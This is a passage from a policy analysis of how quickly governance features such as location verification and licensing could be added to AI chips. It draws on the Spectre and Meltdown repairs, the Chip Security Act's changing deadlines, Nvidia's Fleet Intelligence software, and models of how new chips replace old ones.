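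Nearly all of these figures are judgements. The agreement between some of them is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people wrote or advised on several of the papers. Petrie wrote or co-wrote four of the works discussed here, and Onni Aarne, the co-author of *Part II*, also worked on the CNAS report. Ansari, the most recent of the named works, rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms from published literature but takes its main development-time figure from CNAS.

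The two firmware estimates probably cover different work. One to two months may be enough to write and release a small change, while six months allows for the testing needed against an adversarial owner. Neither estimate comes from someone with public responsibility for Nvidia's firmware, and *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* acknowledges that the answer depends on undisclosed details of the chips.

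The CNAS report's summary gives 18 months to 4 years for adequate hardware security, including protection against tampering. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?* cites the same report for a figure of 4 to 8 years for fully tamper-proof chips. CNAS considered several kinds of opponent, from companies that fear being caught to states that don't care, so the longer figure may apply to the most determined ones. Eighteen months is probably the wrong estimate for securing chips against a state.

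Nvidia's product schedule gives some support to the estimate of over two years for changes to circuits on the chip. According to the forum post, the Rubin generation was due later in 2026 and the next, Feynman, in 2028, so a circuit change that was ready immediately would have shipped in 2028 at the earliest. None of the estimates distinguishes a new stepping (a revision of an existing chip) from a new design, although Intel released the first silicon fixes for Meltdown within 15 months largely because it could put them into revisions already under way.

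This literature hardly discusses the 2018 response to Spectre and Meltdown. Neither of Petrie's papers on licensing mentions them, and none of the estimates in the table is based on how long the repairs took. Ansari and Rohlf use the history of such flaws as a warning about security, not as evidence of how quickly hardware can be fixed. Ansari briefly names Spectre in a list of attacks that show how hard it is to secure enclaves such as Intel's. Rohlf warns that governance features could have side-channel flaws like those in nearly all modern processors, but names no specific flaws.

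The replacement time for older chips is the only figure based on measurement. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips was doubling every 10 months. At that rate it grows about ninefold in 2.7 years and 26-fold in 3.9, so the chips in use at the start would then provide 4 to 11 percent of the total. They would still work but would matter little for training the most advanced models. If growth slowed, they would matter for longer. Petrie and Aarne add the time needed to change the designs and estimate that chips with built-in guarantees would displace the others at the frontier in 3.7 to 7.9 years.

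All these periods start when a chipmaker begins serious work, so they do not shorten while that work is delayed. In January 2024, CNAS estimated 18 months to 4 years, assuming that leading chip companies would do the work. Two years later, according to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, those companies had not led the work on tamper protection, and no flexHEG projects were active, despite about $4 million in funding and a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024. Petrie and Aarne had wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but any version that needs new circuits on the chip will almost certainly miss that date.

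## 2025 to 2026: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia's location software

In May 2025, US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported advanced AI chips. The bill is the closest current example of a governance feature that lawmakers want quickly. Congress had not passed it by the start of December 2026. By then, Nvidia had built software that estimates where its chips are and had announced that some customers would have to use it.

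The bill is a response to smuggling. US export controls are meant to keep the best AI chips out of China, but Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a smuggling trade worth billions of dollars. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabels them and ships them on to China. Shipments range from a handful of chips to as many as 10,000. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls, has few resources to trace them.

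Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". In December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

### What a round trip proves

Delay-based location verification converts the time a chip takes to return a signed reply to a "landmark server" at a known place into a limit on the chip's distance. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Since the signal has to go there and back, each millisecond of round trip allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance:

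greatest distance in kilometres = 150 × (round-trip time − signing time), with both times in milliseconds

A cautious regulator would set the signing time to zero. That makes the limit looser than necessary, but an owner could not make the chip seem closer by signing faster than expected.

Suppose a chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, and the regulator wants to rule out Shenzhen, a Chinese city about 2,500 kilometres away where vendors have openly sold Nvidia's H100. A signal needs at least 16.7 milliseconds to travel from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply from the chip after 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 kilometres and can't be in Shenzhen. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the limit is 3,000 kilometres, so the chip could be in Shenzhen or near the server on a congested network.

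Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so a regulator could count 100 kilometres per millisecond instead of 150. This would tighten the distance limits, but an owner could then use a microwave radio link, which is faster than fibre, to keep a chip beyond them without detection.

The margin is smaller near a border. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a chip there would have to answer a server in the same city in under a millisecond. Landmark servers would be placed close to the data centres they check because of distance and slow networks. IAPS estimates that this would take 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Ansari cites a lower estimate of several dozen servers, but even the IAPS total is very little for this industry. According to Faisal, Nvidia made $2.4 billion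 in a single recent quarter just from selling its less advanced chips in China.

Satellite positioning would not be an easy substitute, because GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

A chip that is not connected to the internet sends no replies. The regulator therefore has to treat a missing reply as a warning, which it can do only if it has a list of the chips that should reply. The Chip Security Act would allow the Commerce Department to keep such a list but would not require it to.

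### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. Data-centre operators can use it to see all their Nvidia chips in one place, monitor the chips' health and check their integrity cryptographically, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. It is free, and Nvidia also offers it as an open-source project. It estimates a chip's location from server data and the delay in the servers' communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not elaborate on whether it could prevent smuggling.

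At first, customers could choose whether to install Fleet Intelligence. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They will use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. Nvidia said the software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, a small share of the millions it has sold. The announcement came a day before Huang was due to appear before Congress. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) says that Bloomberg's reporters called it a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls.

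The new rule seems badly matched to the smuggling that Grunewald describes. A shell company that buys servers and resells them is not a cloud provider, and it has no reason to install tracking software before it disappears. Nvidia's checks of customers' sites after delivery may catch some of these cases. The rule is better at encouraging honest companies to use the software than at catching smugglers. International Computer Concepts, a reseller, has a base in Malaysia, one of five countries for which the US began requiring export licences in November 2026. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the company, told Martin that if a promise to use Fleet Intelligence helped customers in Malaysia get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

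### Two timetables for the same bill

The bill's deadlines have become longer since May 2025. A redraft of the *Chip Security Act* dated 15 July (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) contains both the original deadlines and longer ones. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a later version in March 2026, and *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes that version at length. Rehman is a blogger without legal training, but the dates are clear in the quoted passages.

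| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a first set of security mechanisms on exported chips | Within 180 days of enactment | Within 1 year |
| Exporters have to report diversion or tampering | Within 180 days | Within 1 year |
| Commerce finishes a study of further mechanisms | Within 1 year | Within 2 years |
| Commerce requires further mechanisms | Within 2 years of the study, if it finds them appropriate | May do so within 2 years of the study |
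| Latest date for the last step | 3 years after enactment | 4 years after enactment |

If the March version became law in December 2026, the first mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and any further ones by December 2030, though the Commerce Department could act sooner. Rehman suspects that lobbying by the chip industry lengthened the deadlines, but offers no evidence.

The wording also became weaker. The May 2025 version required chips to be "outfitted with" mechanisms that verify location. The July redraft required only that mechanisms "secure" them, and it allowed methods other than timed replies to a landmark server. An inspector could audit the site periodically, or an American company in control of the chips could certify that they were all still there. Rehman reads the March text as requiring only one of these methods, chosen by the Commerce Department. An exporter might therefore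 comply in 2027 without any change to the chips or their software. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits, so an owner could prepare the site before the inspectors arrived.

The two stages resemble the split between patches and silicon in 2018. In the first, the Commerce Department may require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law, which in practice means procedures, software and firmware. The second leaves time for new hardware. The May version required the department to study protection against tampering, verification of workloads and ways to change how a smuggled chip works, and the strong forms of these probably need new circuits or enclosures. There is no sign that the drafters took the idea from Spectre, since anyone who sets deadlines for chips has to allow for software changing sooner than circuits.

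The deadlines are also similar in length to those of 2018. The original 180-day deadline was slightly shorter than the embargo on Spectre and Meltdown. The one-year deadline is somewhat longer than the nine and a half months between Horn's report and Intel's announcement of working microcode for all its recent processors.

Intel planned its software fixes and its new circuits together from the start, whereas the Chip Security Act calls for a study before requiring any further mechanisms. A chipmaker that waited for the study's result might not begin designing them until two years after enactment. Intel was selling processors with silicon fixes for both Meltdown and Spectre variant 2 within two years of the flaws' disclosure.

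The second stage may also never produce new silicon. The July redraft states that nothing in the bill directs the Commerce Department to require location verification in hardware, or any mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. It also seems to drop workload verification and changes to smuggled chips from the list of study topics. In the March version, the department "may" require further mechanisms, where the original wording was "shall".

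The requirement also differs from the 2018 patches, which were meant above all for machines already in use. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It would mostly not cover chips already abroad that stay where they are, although the department could still check their location.

### Whether the technology is ready

Chip companies have disputed the bill's feasibility from the beginning. In a July 2025 letter, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, and other industry groups called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a full technical review before any legislation. The association opposed the bill again in March 2026, calling its mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

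The bill's 180-day requirement covered only what was feasible on existing chips. Some critics called the deadline unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years, but the bill did not require such changes within 180 days. As Petrie pointed out to Transformer, Nvidia's processors already contain the key that location verification needs. IAPS estimated that deploying the feature could take as little as six months, and its research suggested that the firmware update might cost less than a million dollars.

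However, six months is about 180 days, so the original deadline left no slack even on the most optimistic estimate. Intel took seven weeks to replace its faulty microcode in 2018. A setback of that length would have made the first stage late under the original deadline, but the one-year deadline leaves room for it.

It was already too strong to call the method "untested" in March 2026. Researchers had demonstrated it on H100 chips, using ordinary servers rented from Google's cloud, and Nvidia had announced Fleet Intelligence three months earlier. But nobody seems to have tested the method at scale against an owner who was trying to cheat.

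In November 2026, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who sponsors the bill in the House with colleagues from both parties, gave a different account of Nvidia's views. He told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said in technical discussions that the company could implement the safeguards. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes Foster describing their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) adds that Foster did not ask the company why it was not adopting such tools voluntarily.

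This is a recollection of a private conversation by one participant, a politician who wants the bill to pass. It is still believable, because Nvidia announced 18 days later that it would require some customers to use location software. The association could also have been right about other members. The bill covers chips by their export classification, regardless of who designs them, and another company's chips might lack the signing keys that Nvidia's have.

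Much of the disagreement comes from using "feasible" to mean two different things. Nvidia can evidently estimate where a cooperative customer's chip is, and could do so within the bill's first deadline. It is much less certain whether Nvidia can locate a chip held by a smuggler who has extracted its key or simply keeps it offline.

### Backdoors and lost customers

Foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to an American company. After the bill was introduced, Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors and argued that both are bad ideas. Transformer points out that delay-based verification needs neither and does not expose the data a chip processes.

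A customer who accepts all this could still reasonably worry about what a later update might add. The same worry applies to every update for a chip that runs only firmware signed by its maker, so buyers of Nvidia's chips already have to trust the company this much, even without a location check.

The commercial argument is harder to dismiss. If customers left for Huawei, the US would lose both the sales and any knowledge of where the chips were. In 2025 Chinese chips were still far behind in quality and supply, so most buyers had little choice, but that could change well within the four years that the March timetable allows. To address this risk, the July redraft would have required the Commerce Department to assess foreign competitors every year and allowed it to waive the bill's requirements under some conditions if their chips were undermining the law. The redraft also offered buyers incentives,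 including the possibility of larger shipments and faster licences for chips with better security.

### From committee to the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which made the bill more urgent.

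Supporters of the Chip Security Act then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this a significant endorsement. Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two other export measures.

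On 4 December the final text of the defence bill had not yet appeared, so the Chip Security Act could still be dropped from it. In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied to have another export measure, the Gain AI Act, taken out. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it probably still allows a choice of methods.

By then the bill had been before Congress for about 18 months, three times as long as IAPS thought the engineering might take.

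## How far the precedent carries over to governance features

The years 2017 to 2019 show how long chipmakers needed to repair processors for owners who wanted the repair. A governance feature is harder, because somebody first has to decide what it should do, and the owner may then refuse it. But AI chips also have advantages that PCs lacked in 2018. A few companies design and own most AI chips, and the chips' total computing power is growing so fast that new ones soon provide most of it.

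### Owners who may not want the update

A patch installed in 2018 immediately protected the owner's servers, whatever other owners did, so patching half of all servers protected roughly half of them. A location check or a licence on an AI chip mainly benefits people other than the chip's owner, and its value depends on how many chips have it. Someone who wants to break a rule will use chips that lack the feature, so covering half of all AI chips might achieve very little.

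The simplest way to deliver a governance feature is to publish a signed update and let owners decide whether to install it. Petrie and Aarne think this is enough if the chip only reports what it has been doing, because the report also includes which version of the rules the chip is running. As with Intel's SGX, whoever receives the report can then refuse outdated machines. Voluntary updates are not enough if the feature must block something, since an owner could choose not to install the update.

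The third volume of the same study, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes firmware updates that expire. Each version would last for a set period, such as three months, tracked by a clock on the device. The device would then lock until its owner installed a newer version. Like licensing, this would work only on chips that already had the feature.

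Even a forced update leaves room for cheating. A government could wait until its rivals had installed a stricter set of rules, then use its remaining weeks on the old version to do what the new rules prevent. It could also report some chips as lost in transit, so that it never had to prove which version they were running.

Many owners would probably cooperate, especially large American cloud companies, which have to obey American law. But the owners who refuse are likely to be the ones the feature is meant to stop. The share of chips with the feature therefore overstates how well it works.

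How well a governance feature must resist tampering by the chip's owner depends on its purpose. Aarne and Petrie note that breaking a rule on AI development would require tampering with many chips, while extracting a powerful model might require tampering with only one. A lock that takes a week of laboratory work to defeat on each chip could therefore be good enough to limit large training runs but useless for protecting a model.

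### Deciding what the feature should do

The engineers who repaired Meltdown knew that programs had to work as before and that the kernel's memory had to stay private. Most of the tests they needed already existed.

A new governance feature has no earlier behaviour to restore. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists location verification, workload verification, tamper protection and limits on how owners use chips among the unsolved problems. Location verification has advanced since then, and it is the easiest of these to specify because the chip only has to sign a reply quickly.

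Specifying a rule on AI development is harder. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that a regulator might be able to prove that a model took fewer than a certain number of operations to train, but someone would still have to show that this limit reduces the danger. They treat that as a separate problem and do not try to solve it.

Even defining which chips a rule covers can take more than one attempt. In October 2022 Nvidia began selling the A800, a version of its A100 chip that complied with US export controls on China, and the H800 followed. Together they made up about a fifth of Nvidia's AI chip revenue until the US revised its definition to ban them in October 2023, according to Epoch AI. Aarne and Petrie think the revised definition worked, because buyers turned from legal workarounds to smuggling. The government took a year to correct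 a few thresholds in a written rule. An update could correct a similar mistake in firmware, but a mistake in the circuits would remain in every chip already sold.

The more ambitious features need research before anyone can write a specification. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop verification hardware with an open design that outsiders can audit. The programme would produce a mature prototype, which chip companies would still have to turn into a product. The institute calls for public funding because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives to do the work itself. In 2018, by contrast, Intel already had an incentive to act because its own products were at fault.

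### Trusting whoever signs it

Owners of Intel processors had already accepted that only Intel could sign their microcode. A government relying on a governance feature to restrain a rival would want more assurance, and so would the rival. Either might suspect a hidden weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

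Aarne and Petrie suggest several ways to build trust. Experts from all sides could review an existing design, or work together on a new one and justify every choice. If the governments could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own security processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors produced different results. Aarne and Petrie think buyers could tolerate this duplication even if it raised the added cost from 5 to 10 percent.

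The governments would also have to monitor the factories. Inspectors might examine one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the inspectors would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of picking at least one of them. Intel's customers in 2018 had no comparable way to check its chips, and few would have thought they needed one.

In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, the factory installs the public keys of several major states or groups of states in each device, and every update needs all their signatures. This prevents one government from imposing a rule that hurts another, but it also lets a single refusal block an urgent correction. A government that had secretly defeated the check on its own chips could refuse to sign anything further, and everyone else's chips would lock when the current version expired.

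To avoid this, a majority could extend the life of the existing version without agreeing on a new one. But if that version were faulty, extending it would leave the fault in place. Intel could withdraw its bad microcode after two weeks because it needed nobody's permission. An international system with several signatories would almost certainly be slower, and there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

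### Fewer companies to deal with

Spectre affected billions of devices, and many owners had to wait for their computer makers to approve Intel's microcode (Bekker 2018). AI chips are much more concentrated. Nvidia chips provide over 60 percent of total AI computing power, and chips designed by Google and Amazon provide most of the rest, according to Epoch AI.

Ownership is just as concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of that computing power. A government that persuaded these five companies to install an update could therefore reach most of the world's AI computing power.

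The owner of a chip is often not its user. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power under long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A cloud company can update its chips even if the tenant has something to hide, but it may hesitate if the tenant is one of its largest customers.

AI hardware also offers several places to put a new check. Petrie and Aarne report that each Nvidia chip contains between 10 and 40 small processors for jobs such as security and chip management, and that one of these can reach everything on the chip. Nvidia could program them with signed firmware. Some servers also have a plug-in management module that an operator can replace without changing the main circuit board, whereas no plug-in part could have repaired Meltdown. A modified module would be fairly easy to install, but most data does not pass through it, and an attacker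 might feed it false readings.

American law would reach most of these chips without a treaty. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. This legal reach is more useful for supervising American companies than for addressing concerns about China.

### A programme that starts in January 2027

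Suppose the US government decides on 1 January 2027 that it urgently needs a simple feature, such as a location check or a basic licence. The chipmakers agree and start that day, with one team working on firmware and another on new circuits.

The engineering times in the table come from Intel's response to Spectre and Meltdown. The other times are illustrative assumptions, not based on published estimates.

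| Step | Firmware | New circuits | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | 3 months | 6 months | Assumes a simple feature with a published design; circuits need more care because nobody can correct them later |
| Design, testing and release | 9.5 months | 15 to 22 months | Intel, 2017 to 2019 |
| Outside review | 3 months | 6 months | Assumes that independent experts attack the design and the chipmaker fixes what they find |
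| Consent | 6 months | 6 months | Assumes that owners install the firmware, and that large buyers and allied governments accept the circuits |
| Total | 21.5 months | 33 to 40 months | Steps follow one another |
| Date | Mid-October 2028 | October 2029 to May 2030 | |

If the work took only as long as Intel's did, the firmware would be ready in mid-October 2027 and the first new chips between April and November 2028. The extra steps delay the firmware by a year and the chips by a year and a half.

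The firmware figure is based on the nine and a half months Intel took to produce working microcode for all its recent processors. Intel released a first version two months sooner but recalled it because it was faulty. A government in a hurry might plan around the earlier date and risk a similar recall.

Some steps could overlap. If review and consent happened entirely during the engineering, the firmware would be in use by mid-January 2028 and the new chips would arrive between October 2028 and May 2029. The overlap would be risky for the circuits, because a serious flaw that a reviewer found after the factory had made the masks could delay the work by months.

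The low end of the range for new circuits assumes that a suitable revision is already under way, as it was at Intel. Nvidia also revises its chips between generations. Epoch AI reports that Nvidia began shipping the B200 in late 2024 and the B300, which has a different main die, in the middle of 2025. A feature that was ready in time might go into such a revision instead of waiting for the next generation. It is unknown whether Nvidia could find room for it at short notice.

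Published estimates are broadly compatible with these dates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates one to three years to add a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers. For new chips it estimates two to five years, including the time until they make up most of the stock. Petrie and Aarne think a full version of their system could be in use within two to four years, as firmware or added hardware, if it proves easy to integrate. That is slower than the firmware in the example, as expected for a much more complicated feature.

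Six months to get consent might be enough for American companies and close allies, but it is far too short for a treaty between rivals. If China insisted on a jointly designed processor, the engineers would have to start again, and Intel's times would be little help in predicting when they would finish.

Other kinds of verification could fill some of the gap. Baker and colleagues describe whistleblower programmes and interviews with AI companies' staff, neither of which needs new technology. They are unsure how well these would work, because a government could choose loyal staff and keep their number small.

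### How quickly new chips outweigh old ones

A firmware update can reach chips that are already in use. Intel left some of its older processors out of its 2018 updates, but a similar omission for AI chips would affect very little computing power. If recent growth rates continue, chips sold before 2023 will account for less than 1 percent of AI computing power by October 2028.

New circuits reach owners only when they buy new chips. A simple model shows how long this takes. Suppose that total AI computing power doubles every D months, that no old chips retire, and that every chip shipped after month L has the feature. From month L on, the computing power without the feature stays constant while the total keeps doubling. In any later month t:

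uncovered share = 2^(−(t − L)/D)

If L is 24 months and D is 10 months, the new chips make up half the total at month 34, after one doubling. They make up 90 percent at about month 57, because the uncovered share takes 3.32 doublings to fall to a tenth.

The doubling time of 10 months is Epoch AI's older figure for Nvidia's chips. The latest figure, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is nine months and covers all major designers. It is the doubling time for the computing power of chips sold each quarter, not for the total in use, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at that rate too.

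The total may be growing a little faster for now. According to Epoch AI, quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023, then growth slowed to about 2.5-fold a year. The total was still catching up in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates it tripled. Nine months therefore seems a reasonable and slightly cautious value for D.

The table uses it with four values of L. Month 15 is Intel's fastest time with no added delays, and months 33 and 40 come from the worked example.

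| First month in which all new chips have the feature | Half covered | 90% covered | Uncovered computing power, compared with all AI chips in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (April 2028) | Month 24 (January 2029) | Month 45 (October 2030) | 3 times as much |
| 24 (January 2029) | Month 33 (October 2029) | Month 54 (July 2031) | 6 times |
| 33 (October 2029) | Month 42 (July 2030) | Month 63 (April 2032) | 13 times |
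| 40 (May 2030) | Month 49 (February 2031) | Month 70 (November 2032) | 22 times |

Corrected chips would spread much more slowly through ordinary computers than through AI hardware. If the number of computers stayed constant and owners replaced each one after five years, corrected chips would be in half of them after 30 months and in 90 percent after 54 months. If the total stock of AI chips doubled every nine months, corrected chips would make up half of it after 9 months and 90 percent after 30 months.

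That advantage disappears if growth slows. With a doubling time of 18 months and L at 24, the new chips would not reach 90 percent until January 2034. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth is slowing further, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The assumption that no chips retire makes little difference. Epoch AI thinks AI chips typically last three to six years. With L at 24, the new chips reach 90 percent at month 54 in the table. They would reach it at month 48 if every chip retired after exactly three years, and at month 53 if every chip lasted six.

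It is much less realistic to assume that every chip shipped after a certain month will have the feature. Blackwell chips made up most of Nvidia's AI chip sales by mid-2025, but Nvidia was still selling the older Hopper generation late that year. Intel likewise sold new products with old silicon after its first corrected chips came out. Unless the government banned sales of the old models, L would be several months after the new ones launched.

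Other designers would have to take part too. If Nvidia alone added the feature and kept 60 percent of the market, coverage would reach 50 percent at month 47 instead of month 33 and would never exceed 60 percent. If every designer joined but China's 10 percent of the market stayed outside, coverage would approach but never reach 90 percent.

### Why the old chips may still matter

The uncovered share shrinks as new chips are added, but the old chips remain. If the new circuits arrive in January 2029, the chips without them will have about six times the computing power of all the world's AI chips in January 2027. They will still have that much in July 2031, when coverage reaches 90 percent. Each year of delay past January 2029 multiplies the uncovered computing power by 2.5.

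How much old chips matter depends on whether the danger comes only from the most advanced models. According to *Trends in AI*, the computing power used to train those models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, faster than the total supply. At that rate, the largest training run would need 56 times as much computing power after two and a half years, and a collection of old chips would soon be too small for it.

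Critics of rules based on computing power reply that each year, better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with fewer chips. A fixed stock of old chips could therefore produce increasingly capable models. Aarne and Petrie answer that the same improvements also help whoever has the most chips, and that these leaders can use their stronger models to defend against weaker ones. This is a good argument where defence works, but it is less reassuring if some ability is dangerous in itself, however far ahead the leaders are.

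The old chips may also end up with people who want to avoid governance features, since they have a reason to buy old chips and keep them running once most new ones can report their location or refuse to run. Old chips will make up a larger share of chips by number than of computing power, because each is less powerful than a new one. The number matters because inspectors have to find chips one at a time.

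Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing chips, using chipmakers' sales records and the records that export controls already require. Inspectors would then visit data centres at random, and owners might send some chips back to have the feature added. They expect the census to find nearly all the chips, because a few large companies own most of them, but accept that it could not rule out secret government data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring old chips' network traffic or power use with attached devices, which engineers still have to develop and test.

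A census needs no new circuits, so it could begin while engineers were still working on the firmware. A census in January 2027 would have to count about a sixth as much computing power as one taken two years later.
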